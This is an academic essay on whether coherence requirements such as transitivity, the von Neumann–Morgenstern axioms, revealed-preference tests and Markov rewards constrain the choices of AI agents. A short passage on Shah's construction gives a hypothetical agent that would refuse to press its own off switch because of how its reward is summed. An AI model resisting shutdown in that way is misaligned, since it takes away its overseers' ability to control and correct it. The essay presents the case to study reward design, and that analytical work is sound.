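# Whether coherence alone can constrain what an AI agent chooses

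## The question and the ideas it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices ought to fit together. Much of it consists of coherence requirements, which restrict how preferences or choices combine without specifying what the agent should want. The simplest forbids cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Many decision theorists would call an agent with these preferences irrational without asking what A, B and C are. Writers on artificial intelligence have used the same requirements to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. Whether the requirements can support either the charge of irrationality or the predictions depends on what is wrong with having cyclic preferences, and by whose standard.

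Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic in 1955 who has three contracts to choose from. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige is worth the small loss in pay, but prefers C to A, because the difference in pay is large. Each preference looks reasonable by itself, but together they leave the academic unable to say which contract is best, since each is ranked below one of the others. A dean who charges $20 a swap can also move the academic from A to C, then to B, and back to A, with $60 gone. This trick is known as a money pump.

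Both complaints judge the academic by the academic's own ranking. Coherence requirements are attractive because they seem to allow criticism of an agent without disputing what it wants. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome describes two positions named after David Hume. An extreme Humean holds that no preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger, and that no combination of preferences can be irrational either. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks some combinations are irrational, including the circle.

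The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) offers a parallel case about belief. Ravi believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, and a political agnostic may have no view, but all three can agree that he should not hold both. Philosophers call this kind of failing structural irrationality, as distinct from substantive irrationality, which is a failure to respond to the reasons one has.

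### Preference, choice and utility

Most philosophers use "preferring X to Y" to mean judging X more desirable than Y. Decision theorists start from a weaker relation, written X ≽ Y, which means that the agent finds X at least as desirable as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent strictly prefers X to Y. If both hold, the agent is indifferent between them. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap.

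A gap is easy to mistake for indifference. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, distinguishes the two by whether adding a dollar to one option settles the choice. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

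A choice function describes an agent's behaviour, rather than its judgements, by giving the option or options it would take from each menu. The academic's choice function returns A from the menu {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. The three preferences do not determine what it returns from {A, B, C}. Some economists identify preference with the disposition to choose, a doctrine known as revealed preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), this doctrine implies that there are no gaps in preference, because an agent facing a menu always ends up with something. EJT answers that behaviour can still reveal a gap, when the agent fails to respond to the extra dollar.

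A utility function u gives each option a number, so that u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y. The academic has no utility function, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) greater than itself. The numbers represent the agent's preferences, not its pleasure or welfare, and so far they show only the order of those preferences.

Order is not enough once chance comes in. Take a coin toss between options numbered 2 and 4, and another between options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Now renumber the top option 10, which leaves the order as it was, and the averages become 3 and 5. Numbers worth averaging must carry some information about how far apart the options lie. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and after him John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, drew that information from preferences over lotteries. Suppose a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok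 above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and Bangkok must sit at 3/4. (The zero and the unit are arbitrary: 1, 4 and 5 would do as well as 0, 3/4 and 1.)

The expected utility of a lottery L, which yields outcome Oᵢ with probability pᵢ, is the average of the utilities weighted by their chances:

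EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

An agent maximises expected utility if it always prefers the lottery with the higher value of EU.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out which preferences fit this description. In the four axioms below, X, Y and Z are lotteries, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.

- *Completeness.* For any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. Someone who cannot rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty violates it.
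- *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. A buyer who compares one pair of cars by speed, the next by safety and the last by looks may well violate it.
- *Independence.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Z to one that gives Y with probability p and otherwise Z, for any Z and any p between 0 and 1. Anyone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a toss between tea and water to a toss between coffee and water.
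- *Continuity.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. People who cross a road to pick up a dropped $10 bill accept a minute chance of death for a small gain, which is the kind of trade the axiom demands.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms exactly when the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Logicians and economists call this kind of result a representation theorem. Their theorem contains no premise about money pumps or losses, as EJT points out, and no claim that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms.

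The axioms seem to forbid something, since ordinary people break them. In a version of a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais posed in 1953, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first case and the chance of $2,500 in the second. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500) + 0.66u($2,400), or 0.34u($2,400) > 0.33u($2,500). The second requires the reverse. No utility function can produce both preferences, so they violate independence, unless winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different outcome from simply winning nothing.

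### The dilemma

That "unless" causes the difficulty. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates it with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed. The king forbids the prince to yawn. When the prince cannot help it, the king orders him to yawn, and when the prince is then too frightened to yawn, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. Asked to command a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises one for about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody ever disobeys him, but his orders control nothing because he fits them to what will happen anyway. Hubin calls this defect normative triviality.

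A ban on cycles may be a command of the same sort. Hubin imagines Arnold at a spa where entry to any room costs a dollar. Arnold pays to sit in the Jacuzzi, then pays for the sauna, then for the pool, and then to get back into the Jacuzzi. He is back where he started and three dollars poorer, but nobody thinks him irrational, because he wanted some time in each room. An agent that keeps paying to swap A, B and C might likewise want to own each of them for a while, and its behaviour alone could not show otherwise. Gustafsson, who defends the ban on cycles, grants that any sequence of choices would be compatible with the ban if there were no limit on how finely one may describe outcomes.

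The natural fix is to impose a limit by insisting that contract A is the same thing before and after the swaps, apart from the missing $60. But this limit is a view about which differences are worth caring about, and an agent that does care about the difference can ask why that view should govern it. Some philosophers reply that rationality extends to the choice of ends. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) counts Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen among them, but calls this conception of rationality contested and indeterminate, with little agreement even among its supporters about which ends rationality requires.

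A requirement of rationality would ideally have both content and authority, but the two are in tension. It has content if it forbids something, and authority if the agent ought to comply, or has reason to, whatever the agent wants. Here a requirement counts as thin if it presupposes nothing about which outcomes are good or which differences between outcomes matter, and as substantive if it presupposes something about either.

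1. A genuine requirement of rationality has content: some possible pattern of choice violates it.
2. A genuine requirement of rationality has authority over every agent, whatever that agent values.
3. Every coherence requirement is either thin or substantive.
4. A thin requirement has no content, because under a sufficiently fine description of outcomes every pattern of choice satisfies it.
5. A substantive requirement has no authority over an agent that does not share the values it presupposes.
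6. Therefore no coherence requirement is a genuine requirement of rationality.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the circling agent is irrational has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute concerns the claims that thin requirements are empty and that substantive ones lack authority over outsiders.

One way out is to let the agent's own concerns supply the content. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. If the academic cares only about pay and rank, then owning contract A a second time is the same outcome as owning it the first time, and the academic has gone in a circle by their own standards. The requirement itself specifies no values. Its content comes from the agent it applies to, and so does its authority, if it has any. Hubin's own position is similar in holding that reasons rest on an agent's desires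 and values, provided that these are more than a summary of what the agent does.

Another response appeals to the nature of agency. Perhaps nothing counts as choosing or wanting unless its attitudes are coherent to some degree. If so, anything that could ask why it should be coherent is already subject to the requirement. Christine Korsgaard is the best-known defender of a view like this.

With an artificial agent, a designer can also supply the content by deciding which outcomes the system treats as the same. Besold argues that rationality prescribes how human beings should reason, whereas in AI it guides the people who build the machine.

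### Authority and pressure

The claim that a coherence requirement binds an agent can also be causal, meaning that training, competition or the agent's own reasoning may push it towards compliance. An agent can be under this kind of pressure even if it has no reason to comply.

The two senses belong to two literatures. EJT observes that philosophers who offer money-pump arguments usually conclude that agents are rationally required to satisfy some axiom, while writers on AI safety use the same arguments to conclude that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Recent work still draws the second conclusion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains why we might expect agents to behave as utility maximisers by citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and by observing that an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade in a cycle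 and end up poorer. *Absolutist AI* (2023) traces the reasoning to Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work and gives the argument that an advanced agent will see that it would lose out in some situations, and so will have an incentive to conform to the axioms.

Showing that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms does not show that advanced agents will satisfy them. If independence is a requirement of rationality, the many people who choose as Allais described ought to choose otherwise, yet they still choose that way. Gustafsson's case for the axioms also relies on further principles of rationality. One is that the rational status of an option depends only on what the agent can still reach from the point of choice, and not on what it has already passed up. If that principle is true, an agent that lets past options influence its choice is making a mistake, but a machine could still make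 it. The conclusion that advanced agents will satisfy the axioms therefore needs the further premise that they will be rational in precisely the philosopher's sense, and "advanced" may mean only that they are good at getting things done.

The prospect of loss is also not enough to create much pressure. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists what must be true for an agent's vulnerability to lead it to change without outside intervention. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, which may be spread across preferences that it cannot easily inspect. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth attention. The agent must respond to that chance by becoming more coherent, rather than by inferring that losing money is fine because each trade was fine. It must also be able to alter its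 own preferences. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it is possibly so weak that it is often irrelevant.

Pressure on agents to be coherent also doesn't show that they have reason to be. If traders with circular preferences go bankrupt, the remaining traders will have few circular preferences, but this doesn't show what the bankrupt ones had reason to want. Similarly, training a system to rank its options consistently puts pressure on it whether or not it has any reason to comply, or can have reasons at all. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) draws the same distinction between the projects of Gustafsson, who tries to justify the axioms as requirements of rationality, and Thornley, who takes no position on that and asks whether advanced AI systems will obey them.

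Predictions still face part of the dilemma. A forecast needs no authority over the thing it describes, but it does need content. AI Impacts notes that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates exactly that history above every other. A forecast that some future system will be coherent therefore rules out no behaviour unless it also specifies which outcomes the system tells apart. A claim about what the system will care about gives the forecast content. Grace claims that AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and would most likely come to pursue them more shrewdly and consistently.

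## What the theorems rule out and what they leave open

Once the outcomes are fixed, coherence rules out some patterns of preference. Suppose the academic strictly prefers one contract to the other in each of the three pairs. Each pair can go either way, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible patterns. Coherence rules out the two circular ones, in which the academic prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, or the reverse in each pair. The other six are transitive and correspond to the six ways of ranking three contracts.

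The share of possible choice patterns that are rankings shrinks as the list of outcomes grows. A list of n outcomes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and so allows 2 to the power n(n − 1)/2 patterns, but only n! of them (that is, n × (n − 1) × … × 1) are rankings.

| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Transitive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
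| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

Allowing ties makes little difference. If the academic may also be indifferent between two contracts, there are 27 possible patterns of preference over the three, and 13 are coherent. Transitivity also lets an observer infer many preferences from a few. With ten outcomes, the nine preferences between neighbours in the ranking determine the preferences over all 45 pairs.

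The requirements are even stricter when the options involve chance. Given the four axioms, the one indifference that set Bangkok's utility at 3/4, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, fixes the traveller's preference between any two lotteries over the three cities. For example, an even chance of Bangkok or Cardiff has an expected utility of 0.875, and a 4/5 chance of Cardiff with a 1/5 chance of Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.8, so the traveller must prefer the even chance.

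In practice, some axioms constrain choices less than others. The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that continuity conditions rule out nothing when there are finitely many options, so no finite record of choices could show an agent violating them. And if the result of every action is certain, there are no lotteries to compare. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observes in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the axioms then require only transitive preferences over outcomes.

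### Relabelling the outcomes

None of the four axioms refers to a particular outcome, so a coherent agent's preferences stay coherent when the outcomes are shuffled. If the agent has utility function u and σ is any way of shuffling the outcomes, a second agent that ranks X above Y exactly when the first ranks σ(X) above σ(Y) has utility function u(σ(X)). The second agent therefore maximises expected utility too, and by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it satisfies all four axioms. For example, a traveller who ranks Amsterdam highest and Cardiff lowest is just as coherent as the original one.

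The axioms therefore never forbid a strict preference between two different outcomes on its own. If some coherent agent prefers X to Y, swapping the labels gives a coherent agent that prefers Y to X. The same is true of preferences between any two different lotteries, L and M. If each outcome's utility equals its probability in L minus its probability in M, the expected utility of L exceeds that of M by the sum of the squares of those differences, which is positive because the lotteries differ.

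Only combinations of preferences can be incoherent, so coherence alone never predicts a choice. To predict one, an observer has to know some of the agent's other preferences.

An agent that is indifferent between all options passes every coherence test. Its preferences are complete and transitive because it finds each option at least as desirable as every other, and it can't violate independence or continuity because they apply only where there is a strict preference. Such an agent could accept the dean's swaps forever, because it doesn't mind losing $20 each time. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, lists universal indifference as a possible explanation for a creature that just twitches on the ground. Indifference is a poor explanation because it is consistent with the twitching but gives no reason to expect it.

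Theorists who want more from their axioms have to exclude this agent by hand. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, use "rationality" to mean internal consistency, and consider an agent that accepts or rejects contracts. A contract lists a gain or loss for each possible event. Their conditions are as follows:

1. The agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
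2. It finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the reverse contract, with gains and losses exchanged, rejectable.
3. It accepts sums and multiples of contracts that it accepts.
4. It accepts any contract that cannot lose, and does not accept one that is sure to lose.

Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent of this kind behaves as though it assigned a probability to each event and accepted contracts whose expected value is positive. But an agent that finds every contract both acceptable and rejectable also satisfies the first three conditions, as does an agent that seeks out losses. Only the fourth condition excludes them, by assuming that gains are welcome. This assumption is hard to dispute when "reward" means whatever the agent is supposed to pursue, but it is still a premise about what the agent wants.

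### A utility function for any policy

The counts above depend on a fixed list of outcomes. If the list distinguishes outcomes finely enough, even the restrictions on combinations do not rule out any behaviour.

Consider an agent that receives observations and takes actions. Its history is the full sequence of both, and its policy is the rule that determines its next action from its history so far. The policy is deterministic if it always picks out one action. For any deterministic policy, define a utility function on complete histories:

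u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that the policy prescribes at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy always produces a history with utility 1, however the world responds. No history has a higher utility, so the agent maximises expected utility whatever it believes will happen. If its preferences over lotteries of histories are the ones that u generates, they also satisfy all four axioms.

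A small case shows where the content goes. An agent takes A if a bell has just rung and B if it hasn't. A strict preference for A would lead it to take A both times, and a strict preference for B would lead it to take B both times, so no strict ranking of A and B explains what it does. But there are four histories: bell then A, bell then B, silence then A, and silence then B. Rank "bell then A" and "silence then B" above the other two, and the agent gets what it most wants every time. A strict ranking of A and B fits two of the four possible policies, while rankings of histories fit all four. With ten different signals in place of the bell and the silence, the numbers are 2 of 1,024 and 1,024 of 1,024. (Broome's traveller Maurice, whose preferences seem to go in a circle, escapes the charge of incoherence by the same kind of redescription.)

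Shah, who uses the construction against the claim that coherence makes an AI system goal-directed, gives the agent 1 unit of utility at each step where it follows the policy. This works only if every history has the same length. Suppose an agent runs for at most ten steps and its policy is to press its own off switch at the third. It gets 3 units if it presses the switch, but 2 + 0 + 7 = 9 if it refuses once and follows the policy at the remaining seven steps, so an agent that maximised this total would not press it. Scoring the history as a whole instead avoids the problem.

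The policy also has to be deterministic. The expected utility of a policy is linear in the probabilities of its actions, as *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) explains, so some deterministic policy is always among the best. An agent that tosses a coin between A and B maximises expected utility only if A and B are equally good for it. No utility function makes the coin toss strictly better than both, unless the outcomes record how the agent chose.

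Treating an entire history as an outcome is common in the theory of artificial agents. In *Math for AI safety*, the agent's utility function assigns a number to each whole trajectory, and the agent chooses its policy to maximise expected utility. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, also takes interaction histories as outcomes, and notes that complete and transitive preferences over countably many outcomes always have a utility function. (One such function gives the nth outcome in a list a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and sets the utility of X to the total weight of the outcomes that X is at least as good as.) Hibbard considers this flexibility an advantage because it lets a utility function express preferences that people would ordinarily state as rules. For instance, an agent that must never lie can rank every history that contains a lie below every history that doesn't.

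The construction is suspicious because it starts with the agent's policy and derives the utility function from it. No policy could therefore come out as incoherent, and nobody can use the function to predict an action they did not already know.

Grace disputes the conclusion that coherence is therefore empty. Coherence constrains an agent's preferences and beliefs together with its behaviour, so an observer may interpret the behaviour as coherent even though the agent isn't. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple are happily sitting together. In the other, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but only the second contains a conflict. Similarly, the twitching creature might want something that its twitching fails to bring about. Its behaviour would still fit a utility function that rewards twitching,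 but that would not make its actual preferences consistent.

Grace is right that the construction shows only that an agent's behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, not that its actual preferences are coherent. But to show that those preferences are incoherent, an observer needs evidence about them beyond the behaviour they are meant to explain, and Grace grants that it isn't obvious in what sense a creature contains anything that corresponds to preferences. An observer can ask people whether the bell matters to them, but with a machine would need to know something about how it produces its choices, particularly which differences between outcomes affect those choices.

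### Rewards that ignore the past

Coherence rules out some behavior again if we restrict what the utility function can depend on. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually depends on the current state of the environment, the action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. Such a reward function is called Markov. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards from the starting state, with later rewards usually discounted.

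In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a Markov reward function can always convey the task a designer has in mind. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. A ranking of trajectories can express a task such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else reaching a subgoal in under twenty. They proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can capture in some environments. In one example, the agent moves on a grid, the state is its position, and the task is to always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No Markov reward function makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others.

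Another of their examples has an easy proof. An agent alternates between a left state and a right state whatever it does. Each state offers two actions, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Let L₁ and L₂ be the total discounted reward the agent collects in the left state by always taking action 1 or action 2 there, and let R₁ and R₂ be the corresponding totals for the right state. The acceptable policies are worth L₁ + R₂ and L₂ + R₁, and the unacceptable ones are worth L₁ + R₁ and L₂ + R₂. Both pairs have the same sum, so the acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than both unacceptable ones.

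Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues tested many settings, most with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward function. The share of sets with a match fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

But the result does not exclude many individual policies. If a policy depends only on the current state and visits every state, a designer can make it uniquely best by giving a reward of 1 for each action it prescribes and 0 for any other. A Markov reward cannot make certain groups of policies best without making mixtures of them best too. It also cannot make a policy that responds to past events uniquely best if the current state holds no trace of those events. For example, if the bell stopped before the choice and left no trace in the state, the bell agent's policy can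 be optimal only if A and B are tied.

These results all assume that the definition of a state is already fixed. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the restrictions as applying to rewards that are Markov with respect to the same state space that defines the preferences. If the right state also records what the agent did in the left one, a designer can reward doing something different, and the proof above no longer works. If the state on the grid records the previous move, a designer can reward repeating it. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on the state space. They take the states and actions as given, and ask whether the state space would also have to change if rewards could depend on history. They also assume a finite environment, deterministic policies and rewards, and a fixed discount rate.

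The reasons given for studying Markov rewards are practical. They are standard in the field, they fit the idea that a state of affairs has some immediate worth, and the number of possible histories grows so quickly that learning a reward for each may not be feasible. These are good engineering reasons, but they don't show that it is irrational for an agent to care how it reached a state. Using only Markov rewards assumes that the same action in the same state is worth the same however the agent got there, and coherence does not require that. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a result that makes the gap between coherence and Markov rewards explicit. Identifying exactly which tasks a Markov reward can express, when the discount may vary with the transition, required adding two axioms and an assumption to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

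A milder approach treats some rewards as more likely than others. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and taking a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A variant of the second method uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere, and so tends to produce policies that plan further ahead. They consider a policy more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from a reward function rather than to have been picked directly at random.

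Xu and Rivera tested the idea by training classifiers to tell random policies from optimal ones in 10,000 random environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was how often a policy kept the agent in the same state, which more goal-directed policies did less. So we can predict something about how a reward maximiser will behave, at least on average, but the prediction depends on the distribution of rewards. If the rewards were drawn with equal probability from the 0-or-1 utility functions above, one for each policy, the optimal policies would be indistinguishable from random ones.

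### Testing a buyer's choices

Economists can test an agent's coherence without a theory of how the agent works. The test uses a record of purchases, each consisting of the prices and the bundle of goods the buyer chose. If the buyer chose bundle x when bundle y would have cost no more, x is directly revealed preferred to y. If x is revealed preferred to y and y to z, then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, and so on along any chain.

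The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, the buyer never chose y when x was strictly cheaper. Afriat's theorem, published in 1967, shows that a finite record satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, monotone and concave utility function makes every purchase the best that the buyer could afford. (A function is monotone if more goods are never worse, and concave if mixing two bundles is never worse than the same mixture of their utilities.)

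Suppose a buyer takes 1 apple and 2 pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, but takes 2 apples and 1 pear when apples cost $2 and pears $1. Each time, the buyer spends $5 when the other bundle would have cost $4. Each purchase therefore reveals a preference for the bundle bought over the strictly cheaper one, and because these preferences conflict, the two purchases together violate GARP.

The proof of the theorem replaces the search for a utility function with a search for a few numbers. As Andrews sets it out, a record satisfies GARP exactly when there are a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

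uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of bundle s at prices t − cost of bundle t at prices t).

λₜ is roughly how much the buyer values an extra dollar at purchase t. For the apples and pears, the inequalities become u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are both positive. Because the inequalities are linear, a computer can run the same check on a long record of purchases.

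The Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI) measures how severe the buyer's violation is by shrinking the budgets until the violation disappears. At efficiency level e, a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that would have cost at most a fraction e of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e at which the record contains no violation (strictly, the upper limit of such levels). Here the buyer spent $5 each time, and the alternative cost $4. When e is above 0.8, the alternative is still cheaper than the reduced budget, so the violation remains. At 0.8 the alternative costs exactly the reduced budget, and the violation disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, which means the buyer chose as if willing to waste up to a fifth of the money.

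The index can equal 1, the score for perfect consistency, even when the record violates GARP. Suppose a buyer takes 1 apple and 1 pear when both fruits cost $1, and 2 apples when apples cost $2 and pears $1. The 2 apples would also have cost $2 on the first occasion, and the mixed bundle would have cost $3 instead of $4 on the second, so the record violates GARP. But any reduction of the first budget makes the 2 apples unaffordable and removes the violation, so the index is 1. Andrews, who wants to use such measures as training penalties for AI models, proves that this happens with probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous distribution and the buyer always spends the whole budget.

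We can therefore use GARP to show incoherence from behaviour alone, which the construction from policies seemed to make impossible. How often buyers violate it depends on the budgets. Suppose a buyer has $5 at each of the two sets of prices above and picks at random from the bundles that cost exactly $5, with fractions of a fruit allowed. Each bundle has a 1/3 chance of being affordable at the other prices. The buyer violates GARP if both are, which happens one time in nine. A buyer who spends the whole budget can't violate GARP if there is only one good or if relative prices never change.

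The test also depends on an assumption about what the buyer wants. Afriat's theorem requires a locally nonsatiated utility function, meaning that near every bundle there is another that the buyer strictly prefers. Suppose the buyer chose x when y was strictly cheaper. Some bundle close to y was then both affordable and better than y. Since the buyer chose x, x was at least as good as that bundle, and so strictly better than y. Without nonsatiation, y might have been just as good as x. Someone who wants any three pieces of fruit, and has no use for more fruit or more money, can make the same purchases as the buyer of apples and pears without being inconsistent. A utility function that gives every bundle the same number fits those purchases and any others.

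Nonsatiation is a substantive premise, though a small one. It doesn't specify which goods the buyer likes, and most buyers meet it, since most people have a use for another dollar. For buyers who do, the theorem needs no further assumption about tastes, because if any locally nonsatiated utility function fits the record, a continuous, monotone and concave one does too. Many functions usually fit the same record, and, as Andrews stresses, passing the test does not restrict which of them describes the buyer.

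Applying GARP also means treating 1 apple and 2 pears as the same bundle on both occasions. Suppose the buyer regards a pear on Monday and a pear on Tuesday as different goods. Then Tuesday's bundle was not for sale on Monday, so neither purchase shows a preference between the two bundles, and any record of purchases satisfies GARP.

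## Who decides which outcomes are different

Maurice is choosing a holiday. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and he prefers staying home to Rome because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks staying home would be cowardly. He considers choosing Rome over the mountains cultured, not cowardly. John Broome used this case in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and again in *Can a Humean be moderate?* to argue that coherence requirements have no content unless rationality also limits what people may care about.

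Maurice strictly prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, yet he has an intelligible reason for each. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that such cases are easy to produce. They require only two considerations, such as boredom and cowardice, at least one of which matters in some comparisons but not in others.

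The usual defence of transitivity is that H stands for two outcomes. Let Hᵣ be staying at home with Rome on offer, and Hₘ be staying at home with mountaineering on offer. Only Hₘ is cowardly. Maurice's preferences become Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ, which is not circular because Hᵣ and Hₘ are different outcomes.

Unfortunately, the same defence works for everyone. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, who wants the highest return and is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen. He prefers Fiat to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but he would hate to buy Fiat when he could have bought Volkswagen. Herb seems confused, yet his preferences are as transitive as Maurice's if "Fiat with Renault on offer" and "Fiat with Volkswagen on offer" are different outcomes.

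We can label any option with the alternative that the agent turns down to get it. Three options then yield six outcomes, each of which occurs in only one of the three pairwise choices. Because the choices share no outcomes, the agent's preferences in them can't form a cycle. There are 720 strict rankings of the six outcomes, and each of the eight possible patterns of choice fits exactly 90 of them. Transitivity ruled out two of the eight patterns when there were three outcomes, but now it rules out none. Distinguishing outcomes more finely has removed the constraint on choices, as it did with the utility function that fits any policy.

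### Requirements of indifference

Broome infers that rationality must sometimes forbid people to treat a difference as important. He calls a difference between two outcomes a justifier if it makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He offers two ways of imposing the restriction, which he thinks amount to the same condition. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ by a justifier. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ by a justifier.

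Suppose the shares Herb turned down are not a justifier. If we use the first method, Fiat is a single outcome and his preferences are circular. If we use the second, there are two Fiat outcomes, but Herb must rank them equally. He can't do that while he ranks one Fiat outcome above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above the other Fiat outcome. Maurice may escape this criticism. According to Filipović's account of Broome's view, Maurice has a justifier if staying at home really would be cowardly, because cowardice makes the outcome worse.

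Splitting home into two outcomes, according to the alternative on offer, was enough to remove Maurice's circle, and splitting Rome or mountaineering would have worked too. A circle of three options is therefore irrational only if rationality requires the agent to value each of the three the same whichever alternative is on offer. Many such requirements are easy to accept. It would be odd, for example, to value a trip to Rome more because the alternative was a trip whose name has an even number of letters. But each requirement is still a claim about what is worth caring about.

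If rationality requires indifference between Hᵣ and Hₘ, then preferring Hᵣ to Hₘ is irrational whatever else Maurice prefers. This is a problem for the moderate Humean, who criticises only combinations of preferences.

### Preferences that no choice can reveal

The moderate Humean could reply that transitivity still applies to the longer list of outcomes. Since Maurice prefers Hᵣ to R and R to M, he must prefer Hᵣ to M. He must also prefer both R and Hᵣ to Hₘ. If he lacks any of these preferences, we can call him incoherent without telling him what to care about.

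But Maurice could never choose between Hᵣ and M. If mountaineering is on offer, staying home means turning it down, which is Hₘ, not Hᵣ. He also could never choose between R and Hₘ, or between Hᵣ and Hₘ. Broome distinguishes practical preferences, which a person could act on, from non-practical ones like these. Six fully labelled outcomes form 15 pairs, only three of which are practical. Whatever the three practical preferences are, there are non-practical preferences that make the full set transitive. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, quotes Broome's conclusion that even a moderate Humean must allow people any pattern of practical preferences.

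The conclusion would be less damaging if we had an independent way to find out someone's non-practical preferences. A man who is indifferent between Hᵣ and Hₘ, and just as even-handed about Rome and mountaineering, is incoherent if his choices go in a circle. So the Humean needs these preferences to be facts about him that don't depend on his choices. In *Ethics out of Economics* (1999), Broome adopts the economists' definition of preference as a disposition to choose. Under this definition, a preference between Hᵣ and M makes no sense, because nobody could face that choice.

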